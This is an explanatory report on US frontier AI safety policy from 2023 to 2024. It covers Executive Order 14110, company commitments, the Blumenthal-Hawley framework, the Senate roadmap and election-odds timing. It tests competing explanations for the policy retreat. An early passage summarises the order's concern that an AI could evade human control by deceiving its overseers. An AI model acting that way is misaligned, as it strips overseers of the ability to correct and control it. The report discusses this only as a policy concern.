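# Did the US Retreat from Frontier AI Safety Policy Begin Before the 2024 Election? The Evidence of Timing

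## What US frontier AI safety policy consisted of at the end of 2023

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2023 these included OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2, which could write computer code, and prose on almost any subject. Frontier AI safety policy means government measures meant to prevent severe harm from such models. Examples include rules on testing, reporting and liability, and licensing, which requires developers to get government permission to train or release certain models. Frontier AI safety is a small part of AI policy, which mostly deals with issues like discrimination, privacy, fraud and jobs.

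*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed that October, describes three kinds of severe harm that an AI model might cause. It might help non-experts build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or evade human control by deceiving the people who oversee it. The third is the most disputed, and much of the talk of "existential risk" stems from it.

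In 2025 the federal government moved away from frontier AI safety policy. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the day he took office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), and Congress considered banning most state AI laws. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) treated the change of administration as a major but not sufficient cause of a wider international shift, since some of that shift came before the November 2024 election. Dating the American part of the shift requires knowing the position each actor held in 2023.

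### Statements and promises

The best-known document of that year is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published on May 30, 2023. The statement was that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, and states that no leader from Meta had signed. An open letter in March, which Techdirt's *2023* (2023) describes in a hostile review of the year, had asked for a six-month pause in AI development, but the May statement proposed no policy. Someone could consistently sign it and oppose licensing, so it is a weak baseline for judging anyone's later stance on a particular bill.

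Congress also took up AI. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026). Altman told the subcommittee in 2023 that regulation was essential. Amodei warned it that highly autonomous systems, if unchecked, could "simply make catastrophic mistakes" (quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, 2024). But one hearing dealt with journalism and another with election deepfakes, so the series as a whole does not measure interest in severe harm. Leach also found that the witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and argues that they used the sessions to make some forms of regulation look infeasible or even un-American. That argument depends on how the transcripts are interpreted,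 but the witness list is harder to dispute, and it suggests that the apparent consensus of 2023 formed largely among companies and the senators questioning them.

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, who had announced plans for AI legislation in June, ran a separate series of "insight forums", including one in December titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023), a skeptical participant from a technology think tank, traced most doomsday scenarios to speculation about "God-like AI", a phrase from a viral newspaper article. The White House also had reservations about emphasizing catastrophe. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, points to a speech in London on November 1, 2023, in which Vice President Kamala Harris called existential threats profound and then turned to harms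 that AI was already causing. Because doubts about the focus on catastrophe already existed in 2023, finding them again in 2024 does not show that anyone had changed sides.

Company promises were more specific. On July 21, 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to a list of voluntary commitments at the White House. The fact sheet survives as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), in an online archive of AI policy documents. The companies undertook to:

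- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as biological and cyber misuse;
- share information about risks with governments and with each other;
- guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and publish their systems' capabilities and limits.

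The voluntary commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, according to the text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, so they did not cover GPT-4. The commitments also did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account, as the Associated Press noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023).

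The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered the same issues. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, similarly called them "a bridge to where we need to go" in KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. The fact sheet named an executive order and bipartisan legislation as the next steps. The order followed within about three months, but the legislation had not passed by the end of the year.

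### The Blumenthal-Hawley licensing framework

Senators Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO), who led the subcommittee behind the hearings, announced the most demanding federal proposal on September 8, 2023. The whole text, in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), is five paragraphs long.

The first paragraph of the Blumenthal-Hawley framework proposes licensing. Companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register with a new independent oversight body. To get a license, a company would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The new body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share enforcement.

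The other four paragraphs cover a wider range of subjects. People harmed by AI could sue, and AI companies could not claim immunity under Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post. Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries. Developers would disclose information about training data, accuracy and safety. Consumers would gain a right to human review of some automated decisions, and generative AI involving children would face strict limits.

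The senators named GPT-4, so their license could cover a product already on sale, which the voluntary commitments had avoided. The license conditions concerned a company's procedures, and the text set no level of danger at which the licensing body must refuse a license. It also set no computing threshold, penalty or budget. The senators left those details to a bill, and Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" by the end of the year. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly praised the framework. So did the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, whose *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) urged lawmakers to enact the licensing provisions. The two senators later put forward a bill for federal evaluation of advanced AI, in September 2025, according to Nextgov's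 *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

Other members of Congress had introduced actual bills in 2023 with smaller aims. The American Action Forum's *AI Legislation Tracker* lists one to create a national AI commission and another to require a disclaimer on AI-generated output. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had signed the extinction statement, introduced the commission bill. Neither bill would have put a safety duty on frontier developers.

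### Executive Order 14110 and the AI Safety Institute

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued on October 30, 2023, was the strongest frontier safety measure in force at the end of that year. Most of its eight guiding principles concern subjects other than frontier safety, including workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy and the government's own use of AI. One promotes innovation and American leadership, so leading in AI was already an official goal in 2023. The frontier safety provisions are mainly in section 4. The central one relies on the Defense Production Act, an older law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense, so Biden did not need a new vote in Congress.

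Section 4.2 of the order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Because no one can tell in advance whether a model will perform that well, the order adds a provisional test based on computing power. Companies had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report those as well. Such a cluster would take about twelve days at full theoretical speed to perform 10²⁶ operations.

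A developer above the threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, its security against theft of the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a system's flaws. Until official test guidance existed, the company had to report the results of any tests it had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication. But section 4.2 only required reporting. It set no pass mark for the tests and gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a training run or a release, which left the order well short of what Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed.

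The order gave Commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to impose the reporting duty. It gave the department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 270 days, until late July, to produce guidelines for red-teaming. At the end of 2023, the duty was therefore still a few weeks away, and safety work was scheduled across the election year. Some of what agencies did in 2024 carried out a decision made in October 2023, so it is weak evidence of how committed the administration still was.

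The administration launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) inside the Commerce Department in November 2023. The institute was created to test models and develop standards, and it was not a regulator. The AI Now Institute later complained that the great majority of efforts labeled as safety were voluntary and industry-led, and that federal legislation had made "vanishingly little progress". Kraus writes more mildly that both chambers of Congress "explored" AI legislation in 2023 and 2024. Both agree that Congress had enacted no licensing system, testing requirement or liability rule for frontier models.

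### Stall, reversal and retreat

Because so little was in place, "retreat" can describe quite different events. In a *stall*, proposed measures stop advancing but existing ones remain. In a *reversal*, someone cancels, weakens or repurposes an existing measure or institution. A *change of rhetoric* is a change in what officials and companies say, whether or not the rules change. *Retreat* here means the overall decline after 2023, made up of all three.

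Kraus's own examples show how easily rhetoric and reversal can be confused. A 2025 statement on AI by the G7 group of rich democracies omits the word "safety", which is a matter of rhetoric. The renaming of the American institute in 2025 was a reversal, because the institute was also given the new task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation, which changed its purpose.

| Position at the end of 2023 | Force | What decline would look like |
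|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, hearings, forums | None | Change of rhetoric |
| Seven companies' commitments | Promise without a named enforcer | Companies drop or ignore them |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework | Proposal | Stall |
| Reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 | Binding once Commerce imposed it; a president could revoke it | Reversal |
| AI Safety Institute | Existing body without regulatory power | Reversal |

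Both items open to reversal belonged to the Biden administration, which had little reason to dismantle its own work. The reversals came only after a change of president, which is roughly what one would expect even if support for frontier safety had already been declining for a year. Evidence of an earlier decline therefore has to come from stalled proposals and changes in rhetoric, which are harder to date.

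### Attention to AI risk in 2023 and 2024

Public attention might help date the retreat. If public concern about severe AI risk peaked in 2023 and then faded, politicians' concern may have faded in response. A good test would use a monthly count limited to severe risk and covering 2023 and 2024. None of the measures below fits that description, and none can identify the month of a peak.

News coverage of AI rose steeply early in the period. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) reports 748 headlines on AI or ChatGPT in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023. *The narratives shaping Artificial Intelligence discourse in 2023* (Corzo, 2023), which uses a media-monitoring firm's data, found more articles on AI in the first five months of 2023 than in all of 2022. Both papers count AI coverage in general. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives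 on AI* (2024) comes closer to measuring coverage of risk. It sorted sentences by the kind of situation they describe and found that language of warning and danger had become more common after ChatGPT's release. All three data sets end by the middle of 2023, too early to show a later decline.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles for those containing both an AI term and a word such as "threat", "fear" or "crisis". The share rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a sharp increase after 2022. The figures are annual, and more coverage of AI would raise them whatever the newspaper's view of the danger. When Shen matched the main topics to a standard list of AI risks, the category for AI system safety and failures received no weight. Severe harm may be a small part of risk coverage generally. In *Global Perspectives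 of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), existential risks accounted for 7.24% of a worldwide news sample, compared with 50.6% for societal risks.

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counts mentions of AI in Congress by two-year session. The session that began in January 2023 lasted until January 2025, so a count in that form would combine the supposed peak and the supposed decline. A later snapshot, *What Washington Says About AGI*, used AI models to collect and score the public statements of every member of Congress. It found roughly 20 who took seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, and 151 who had made no substantial statements on AI. The scoring is noisy and does not cover 2023, but the results cast doubt on whether Congress ever had a broad bloc of worried members. Kraus cites a rise in American searches for "AI race" after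 ChatGPT appeared, but those searches measure interest in competition.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and critic of AI "doomers", makes the boldest claim about timing in Techdirt's *2024* (2024), which says that AI panic peaked and then fell that year. Weiss-Blatt cites policy events, including the veto of California's AI safety bill, but does not measure media coverage or public opinion. It would be circular to use policy defeats as evidence that concern had fallen and then use that fall to explain the defeats.

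The Center for AI Safety's release cites a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. This result does not show how many of those people wanted regulation. Because it comes from a single poll taken near the start of the period, it also does not show whether they still wanted it by the autumn of 2024.

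## The competing explanations and what each predicts about the order of events

Some writers blame the retreat from frontier AI safety policy on Donald Trump's backers in the technology industry, some on company lobbyists, and some on the safety advocates themselves. Others think the interest in safety in 2023 was never deep enough to last. Six explanations recur, and a single article often gives several. They imply different sequences of events, so dates can help to tell them apart.

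### Six explanations

The most familiar explanation is that Trump's election victory and the influence of the tech right turned the federal government against AI rules. The tech right means the technology investors and executives who backed Trump in 2024 and opposed most AI regulation. During the campaign, *The New York Review of Books* traced their support to one item in the Republican platform, which promises to end a "Crypto crackdown" and then addresses AI. The platform also pledged to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, according to *Vibe shifts*, an article from Air Street Press, the publishing arm of a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. If the *Review* is right, these investors disliked regulation before they chose Trump. Early hostility to AI rules among investors therefore fits this explanation, but the change in government policy has to come after the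 election.

Other writers emphasize the companies' role. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024* (2025) describes a contest between warnings of catastrophe and the industry's optimistic vision of AI, which the investor Marc Andreessen and others combined with a case for minimal regulation. That is mostly a claim about public persuasion. Lobbying in the narrow sense, where company representatives ask officials to weaken or drop a measure, leaves better evidence, such as a dated request followed by an amendment that grants it. On Leach's reading, industry witnesses at the Senate hearings made some regulation look infeasible. That would put the start of the pressure in 2023, when support for rules seemed strongest. For the explanation to hold, lobbying must have either increased after that or begun to succeed only later.

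Air Street rejects a popular variant, in which the largest companies promoted safety rules to burden smaller rivals. Companies with that aim should have welcomed SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that would have set safety duties for developers of the most expensive AI models. Air Street observes that big technology companies instead opposed the bill or lobbied hard to weaken it.

Officials may have become less afraid because, by the end of 2024, the public had seen none of the catastrophes that the warnings of 2023 described. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) explains how that could hurt later policy. Advocates usually hedged their warnings, but the hedges got lost in hurried meetings and press coverage, and officials remembered the dire scenarios. When evidence then suggested that current models added little biological risk, the advocates who had stressed that risk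 lost credibility. Leicht, who works at an AI policy think tank, calls this a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect but still considers the risks real. This explanation depends on what officials could see in 2024, so dangers that appeared later do not refute it.

Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* partly supports this account but also raises a problem for it. Another group of critics, the AI ethicists, had warned that AI would spread lies and entrench discrimination. According to the article, these dangers had grown since ChatGPT's release, yet the ethicists also lost their influence at leading companies. If failed predictions explain why one group lost influence, the ethicists should have gained some, because their predictions had held up better.

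Nirit Weiss-Blatt's review of 2024 in Techdirt criticizes the advocates' proposals as well as their predictions. Weiss-Blatt argues that advocates frightened people into supporting strict rules, and that those who listened came to regret it. The examples include a 20-year pause in AI development, where the open letter of March 2023 had asked for six months, and a government-funded report by Gladstone AI that raised the possibility of jail for people who release certain models. Weiss-Blatt also says the Center for AI Safety proposed banning open-source models trained with more than 10²³ operations. That is a thousandth of the main reporting threshold in Biden's order, and low enough to cover Llama 2, which Meta had already released. Weiss-Blatt does not date most of these proposals, and a proposal can only have provoked a defeat that came after it.

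Leicht makes a milder version of the overreach argument. Rules for technology that does not yet exist impose paperwork immediately and bring benefits, if any, years later. This makes them unpopular and gives opponents of all regulation something to rally against. Critics of California's SB 1047 kept opposing it even after its sponsors made substantial concessions, and they would need less time to organize against the next bill. Leicht thinks advocates should have spent 2023 and 2024 building and protecting AI safety institutes, which attracted much less resistance.

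Leicht also supplies the explanation from shallow attention. A policy window is a period when an issue has enough attention for lawmakers to act on it. ChatGPT opened one in late 2022, and Leicht concludes that it was too small for what advocates tried to pass. This resembles the overreach explanation, since in both cases advocates wanted more than they could get, but the two predict different outcomes for a modest bill. It should have passed if overreach was the problem, but if Congress was never very interested, it would probably have stalled too, even with no one fighting it.

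The sixth explanation is competition, which includes commercial pressure and rivalry with China. The two can change independently. Air Street Press' newsletter *The State of AI Report 2024* (2024) says that existential risk took "a back seat" as companies sought to commercialize. The firm's later article adds that a company raising money with an unproven business model does not welcome regulation, even if it hurts competitors equally. Andreessen cited rivalry with China as a reason for light regulation. But Biden's 2023 order already named American leadership as a goal, and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework already included export controls. A concern that was present throughout cannot by itself explain a change, so anyone who blames China has to show that fear of China grew.

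| Explanation | What should come first | Where decline should appear first | Dates that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election and tech right | Trump's victory, or a widespread expectation of it | Republican politicians, then federal agencies and companies that deal with them | Decline among Democrats or companies while few people expected Trump to win |
| Industry lobbying | Requests to weaken or drop a particular measure | The legislature or agency handling that measure | The measure stalled before lobbying against it grew |
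| Harms that did not arrive | Tests or experience suggesting less danger than advocates had forecast | People in both parties who had taken the warnings seriously | Those people lost interest before any such evidence existed |
| Overreach by advocates | A demanding proposal | Wherever lawmakers were considering it | Opponents organized before the proposal, or modest measures failed first |
| Shallow attention in 2023 | A fall in attention to severe risk | Bodies with no deadline and no bill close to passing | Bills kept advancing after attention fell, until opponents stopped them |
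| Competition with China and commercial pressure | New products, fundraising or a Chinese advance | Companies, then officials who worry about rivals | Companies changed position before the pressure on them increased |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, or one could lead to another. A company under pressure to earn revenue might lobby harder, and its lobbyists might find Republicans more receptive. In that case, evidence that the commercial pressure began early would also support the lobbying and election explanations.

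### What dates can settle

Researchers who study the causes of a single case often use a *hoop test*, which an explanation must pass to remain under consideration, though passing proves little. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, lists it among the standard tests for this kind of work. The simplest hoop test is whether the proposed cause came before its effect.

If Trump's victory killed SB 1047, the bill must have died after the vote on November 5, 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 37 days before the vote, so Trump's victory cannot have been the cause. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order 76 days after the vote, which is consistent with the claim that his victory killed the order. But the timing does not show that the election was the whole cause. Years of lobbying or a loss of interest in Congress might have left the order with few defenders, whoever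 won. Kraus uses the same reasoning about France, whose shift away from AI safety began before the American vote.

A timeline can also mislead by starting too late. TASO, a British center for research on higher education, advises evaluators in its guide *Process tracing* to go back far enough to see the supposed cause emerge. A timeline that began in May 2024 would show companies already lobbying and some politicians already skeptical, but not whether either was new.

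Effects can take months to appear. For example, Biden's order scheduled agency work for 2024, and lobbying in 2024 might be the reason a rule was canceled in 2025. Documents are also usually dated later than the decisions behind them, often by an unknown interval.

Sometimes one cause drives several events. ChatGPT's success drew investment into AI, which gave companies more money for lobbying and more reason to release products quickly. If lobbying rose shortly before a bill stalled, the lobbyists may have stopped the bill. But the dates would look the same if the boom had paid for the lobbying and, separately, persuaded legislators that AI was too valuable to slow down.

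The hardest problem for this history is the *anticipation effect*, a change people make before an event because they expect it. *The Trump trade is poised to gain even more momentum* (Maki and Popina, 2024) reported that in July 2024, four months before the vote, investors were already preparing for a Trump victory, which they expected to help bank, health-care and oil stocks. A company or a senator could have prepared for the same result by dropping support for AI rules. So even though the simple claim about SB 1047 fails, people may still have given up on AI rules because they thought Trump would win.

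### How likely a Trump victory looked in 2024

The subtler claim requires that people did anticipate a Trump win, and published odds suggest when. On a betting market such as Polymarket or PredictIt, traders buy a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins, so a price of 53 cents implies a chance of roughly 53%. Statistical models produce similar figures from polls and other data. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) found that markets put Trump's chances 5 to 10 percentage points above the leading poll-based models through the fall of 2024, and that the markets forecast better. For dating anticipation, though, the accuracy of a forecast matters less than whether people believed it, since a lobbyist who followed the markets would have prepared for Trump sooner than one who followed the polls.

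On May 15, when the race was about even, a bipartisan group of senators published its AI roadmap. Polymarket traders gave Trump and Biden a 45% chance each on May 13, according to CoinDesk (2024). On PredictIt, the lead Trump still held in June began only on May 16, according to Ballotpedia's *Donald Trump (R) leads PredictIt's general presidential election market* (2024). The senators must have settled much of the text earlier, when Trump's prospects looked no better. Citi's *A Wild Ride* puts the Republican chance on PredictIt at 45% on April 26. These prices gave the senators no reason to treat Trump's return as likely, though a cautious senator might have planned for either result.

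In mid-June 2024, forecasters disagreed about who was ahead. On June 12, The Economist's *Forecast predicts Donald Trump has a small but clear two-thirds lead* (2024) gave Biden a 34% chance. A day later, Israel Hayom's *Biden and Trump could tie according to latest election forecast* (2024) reported that the polling site 538 had Biden winning 53 of every 100 simulations. PredictIt traders were between the two, with Trump at 53 cents on June 18, according to Ballotpedia. People who expected either candidate to win could therefore find support for their view. House Republicans who opposed AI rules in this period did not need a forecast, because their party already controlled the House.

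The anticipation explanation is most plausible in mid-July. Biden had debated badly in late June, and a gunman tried to kill Trump on July 13. Trump's odds on Polymarket then rose from 60% to 72% (Rowe, 2024, *Trump victory odds on crypto markets jump to 72% post-shooting*), and the Republican chance on PredictIt peaked at 68% on July 16. The Republican platform came out the same month, so companies could see both what Trump's party promised to do about AI and that traders expected him to win. If companies were adjusting to an expected Trump presidency, some should have changed position around this time or soon after.

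Trump's odds fell from their July peak after Biden left the race on July 21. *Traders on Polymarket are betting on Harris's odds of beating Trump* (Webster, 2024) shows his price falling below 60 cents on July 26 and below 45 cents on August 15. By August 21 he was back at 52% on Polymarket against 47% for Kamala Harris, according to International Business Times' *Trump Reclaims Polymarket Lead*, though PredictIt traders still favored Harris. Also on August 21, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and Anthropic gave the bill qualified support. Both companies faced the same election odds, so the odds alone cannot explain why their positions differed.

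When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, Harris was a slight favorite. Silver, in *The 128 paths to the White House*, gave Trump a 44% chance that morning. The 538 model gave Harris 59%, according to *Kamala Harris the slight favourite to win US election*. Three days earlier, PredictIt contracts had cost 57 cents for Harris and 46 cents for Trump, as shown in Ballotpedia's *Kamala Harris (D) maintains lead in PredictIt's 2024 presidential general election market* (2024). Dividing by their $1.03 total puts Trump at about 45%. It is also unclear whether expecting a Trump victory would have made a Democratic governor more or less likely to veto the bill. Newsom might have wanted to avoid a fight with the next administration, or might have thought that California needed its own law because Washington would soon have none.

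These figures don't rule out anticipation, since people often prepare for events they think have less than an even chance. How likely an event must be before they prepare depends on the stakes. Suppose a company that supports a safety bill gains *B* if a Democrat wins and loses *C* if Trump wins, while a company that keeps quiet neither gains nor loses. If *p* is Trump's chance of winning, a company gains on average from supporting the bill only when *p* is below *B* / (*B* + *C*).

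If the gain and the loss are equal, the company should go quiet once Trump's chance passes 50%. Going by Polymarket, it would have had reason to do so for most of the summer but not in mid-August. If the gain is twice the loss, the threshold rises to about 67%, which Polymarket's odds reached only around mid-July. If the loss is three times the gain, the threshold is 25%. Every forecast quoted here was above that, so such a company should have been quiet all along, and changes in the odds would not have affected its behavior.

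The anticipation explanation can therefore fit almost any date unless its proponents say how afraid the companies were. It becomes testable if they claim that companies' positions moved with the election odds. If that is right, companies should have become less supportive of AI rules in June and July, and somewhat more supportive in early August.

### Diagnoses from before and after the vote

Accounts from before November 5 are useful because their writers did not know who would win, so hindsight could not lead them to see every earlier setback as a step toward defeat.

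Axios published its article about the doomers' defeat on May 16, 2024, a day after the Senate roadmap appeared. Ilya Sutskever's departure from OpenAI prompted the article. Sutskever, a cofounder, had first backed and then opposed the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Axios argued that OpenAI had lost its last influential leader known to question Altman's push to release AI quickly, and that every competitor had adopted Altman's approach. It gave two main reasons for the doomers' defeat: people had become used to the limits of current AI tools, and "accelerationists", who think slowing AI down would be a crime, controlled much of the industry's money.

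The headline is broader than the article. Axios wrote that safety advocates still had "some footholds in Washington", that Biden's order was starting to have an effect, and that Congress was just beginning to discuss new legislation. The article is good evidence that, by May, an informed observer thought the argument was over inside the industry but unfinished in government.

Axios had sounded quite different in February, when its *Behind the Curtain* (2024) urged readers to listen to AI developers who warned that their technology could wipe out humanity. But the February column already complained that most people ignored or dismissed such warnings, and the May article recommended it as further reading, so the two pieces don't show that concern collapsed over those three months.

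The other pre-election diagnosis appeared on October 10 in *State of AI Report 2024*, an annual survey of the field (Benaich, 2024). Benaich wrote that discussion of existential risk had "cooled off", especially after the "abortive coup" at OpenAI. That puts an important part of the cooling almost a year before the election and about six months before the Senate roadmap. The accompanying newsletter added commercialization as a cause. It also noted that a president could revoke Biden's executive order "at the stroke of a pen", so the order's weakness was publicly known before Trump won.

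Both diagnoses describe a mood, mostly among people who build AI or invest in it, and neither is based on a measurement. Such people can lose interest in extinction risk without any official doing the same. Research did not shift with the mood either. Air Street, whose staff compiled the October survey, says the survey's section on safety research was its longest yet.

The later accounts explain more but are harder to trust on timing. When Leicht's article appeared on December 3, 2024, SB 1047 had failed and Trump was about to take office, so the failures were easier to see than they had been in May. Leicht's central judgment, that advocates would have done better to wait for more tangible risks, is also about something that did not happen. Leicht concedes that this is less persuasive if dangerous AI arrives suddenly, without a large warning first. The opening of TechCrunch's January 1, 2025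 article, which OODA Loop reproduced, says that the industry's vision of AI drowned out the warnings during 2024 and "also benefited their wallets". This gives a motive but no date more precise than the year, so it can't show whether the companies' campaign came before or after the stall in Congress.

Air Street is the most useful case because it offered explanations both before and after the election. In October, its summary and newsletter mentioned the OpenAI crisis and commercial pressure, but not Trump. In an article after the election, Air Street wrote that technology companies had "rushed to rebrand themselves as champions of American values" as Trump's return became more likely. It cited the willingness of Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to let the military use their technology. The firm may have noticed something in November that it had missed in October, or Trump's win may have made an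 old trend look political.

Air Street invests in AI companies, so it has reason to welcome lighter regulation, and the same article says that much safety research "isn't that scary" and that safety advocates should be reasonably happy with what they had won. The claim about Trump is less self-serving, since it makes the companies look opportunistic. But the article does not date the rebranding, and "likelier" fits two periods, because Trump's odds rose until mid-July, fell for a month, and recovered in the fall.

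## The Senate's AI roadmap of May 2024

On May 15, 2024, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page plan for AI legislation that is usually called the roadmap. The group's members were Senators Chuck Schumer (D-NY), Martin Heinrich (D-NM), Mike Rounds (R-SD) and Todd Young (R-IN). Several advocacy groups accused them of giving in to the technology industry. The roadmap came out almost six months before the election, so if it marks a retreat from frontier AI safety policy, Trump's victory did not cause that retreat.

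### The nine insight forums

The group started in the summer of 2023 with three briefings for senators, the last of them classified. Between September 13 and December 6 it held nine "insight forums", closed meetings where more than 150 experts discussed subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and national security. Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap* that more than 70 senators attended at least one. The first forum brought Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg together with the heads of unions and civil rights groups. The guests at the second, on innovation, included Marc Andreessen and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk.

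The eighth forum, on December 6, dealt with severe harm. The guests included Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as doubters such as Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, and Martin Casado of Andreessen's firm. The senators' summary records that the guests' concern about catastrophic and existential risk "varied substantially", though they agreed on the need for more research. The senators meant the roadmap to identify areas of consensus, and by December 2023 they knew there was little consensus on severe harm beyond support for research.

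The senators also dropped "Doomsday Scenarios" from the forum's title, which in the roadmap is "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". This change of rhetoric can be dated to within about five months, but it is minor, because the summary of the forum still mentions preventing doomsday scenarios.

### What the senators asked for

The roadmap's most expensive request was for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defense AI, as soon as possible. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body that finished its work in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. The commission proposed raising spending from $8 billion in fiscal year 2024 to $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion in 2026. Everyone at the second forum supported at least those amounts. The senators also wanted emergency funding to cover the gap between current spending and the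 commission's target.

They did not draft a bill. They asked the Senate's committees to write separate ones, in their own areas and at their own pace. Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, sorted the requests into funding, new legislation and further study, and many of those that concern frontier AI safety involve study. The senators asked for:

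- funding for the AI Safety Institute and for testing facilities at its parent agency, NIST, without naming an amount;
- a framework specifying when the government should require companies to have a model evaluated before release;
- a "risk regime" based on what AI systems can do, with stand-in measures where tests are not good enough;
- a better definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an estimate of how likely it is and how dangerous it would be, and a policy based on the answers;
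- rules for deciding when a powerful AI system should come under export controls, or be classified in the way that nuclear secrets are.

The roadmap proposed no licensing requirement, new regulator or computing threshold. A committee would have to write a framework and Congress would have to pass a law applying it before any developer had to submit to an evaluation. In the meantime, the roadmap encouraged companies to test their systems thoroughly and not to release any that fell short of industry standards.

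### Comparison with Schumer's speech of June 2023

Whether the roadmap was a retreat depends on where the senators who wrote it stood before. The best record of that is Schumer's June 21, 2023 speech announcing the forums. *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework* sets out five aims: innovation first, then security, accountability, protecting the country's "foundations" (chiefly democracy), and explainability (being able to tell why an AI system gave a particular answer).

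| Subject | Speech, June 2023 | Roadmap, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Innovation as the "north star" | Innovation, in the title and the first chapter |
| Form of legislation | An effort to write comprehensive legislation, with success "not guaranteed" | Separate committee bills |
| Committees | "Key drivers", but too slow if they rely on hearings alone | Responsible for writing the bills |
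| Federal spending | An open question, including whether any was necessary | At least $32 billion a year |
| Explainability | Congress needs to require it of companies | Committees should explore whether to require it |
| Company safeguards | Companies may not adopt them unless competitors must | Encouragement to test and to meet industry standards |
| Severe harm | A promised forum on "doomsday scenarios" | "Doomsday scenarios" in the introduction, and a study of AGI |
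| Evaluation before release | No specific proposal | A framework for when to require it |
| License or new regulator | None | None |

The priority given to innovation did not change. Schumer used the phrase "north star" in both the 2023 speech and the roadmap's release. Fung's CNN article *Chuck Schumer and bipartisan group of senators unveil plan to control AI* also connected the spending request to the senators' earlier commitments. Anyone who cites the roadmap's emphasis on innovation as evidence of a retreat has to explain why it was already there eleven months earlier, when interest in AI safety was supposedly near its height.

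Schumer did abandon his ambition to pass comprehensive legislation. Early in May 2024 he told a conference that the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan", as Miller and colleagues reported. In 2023 he had warned that if Congress took its usual path through hearings, AI would have "evolved into something new" before it acted, yet the roadmap returned the work to much the same process. But he had hedged the ambition from the beginning, saying in 2023 that committees must lead and that a comprehensive law might prove too difficult.

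The roadmap softens most clearly on explainability, which goes from a requirement to a question for committees. This is a retreat on AI regulation, but it has little to do with frontier safety, since the roadmap discusses explainability mainly for uses such as lending, housing and health care. The roadmap is more specific about severe harm than the speech, which offered a forum but no policy.

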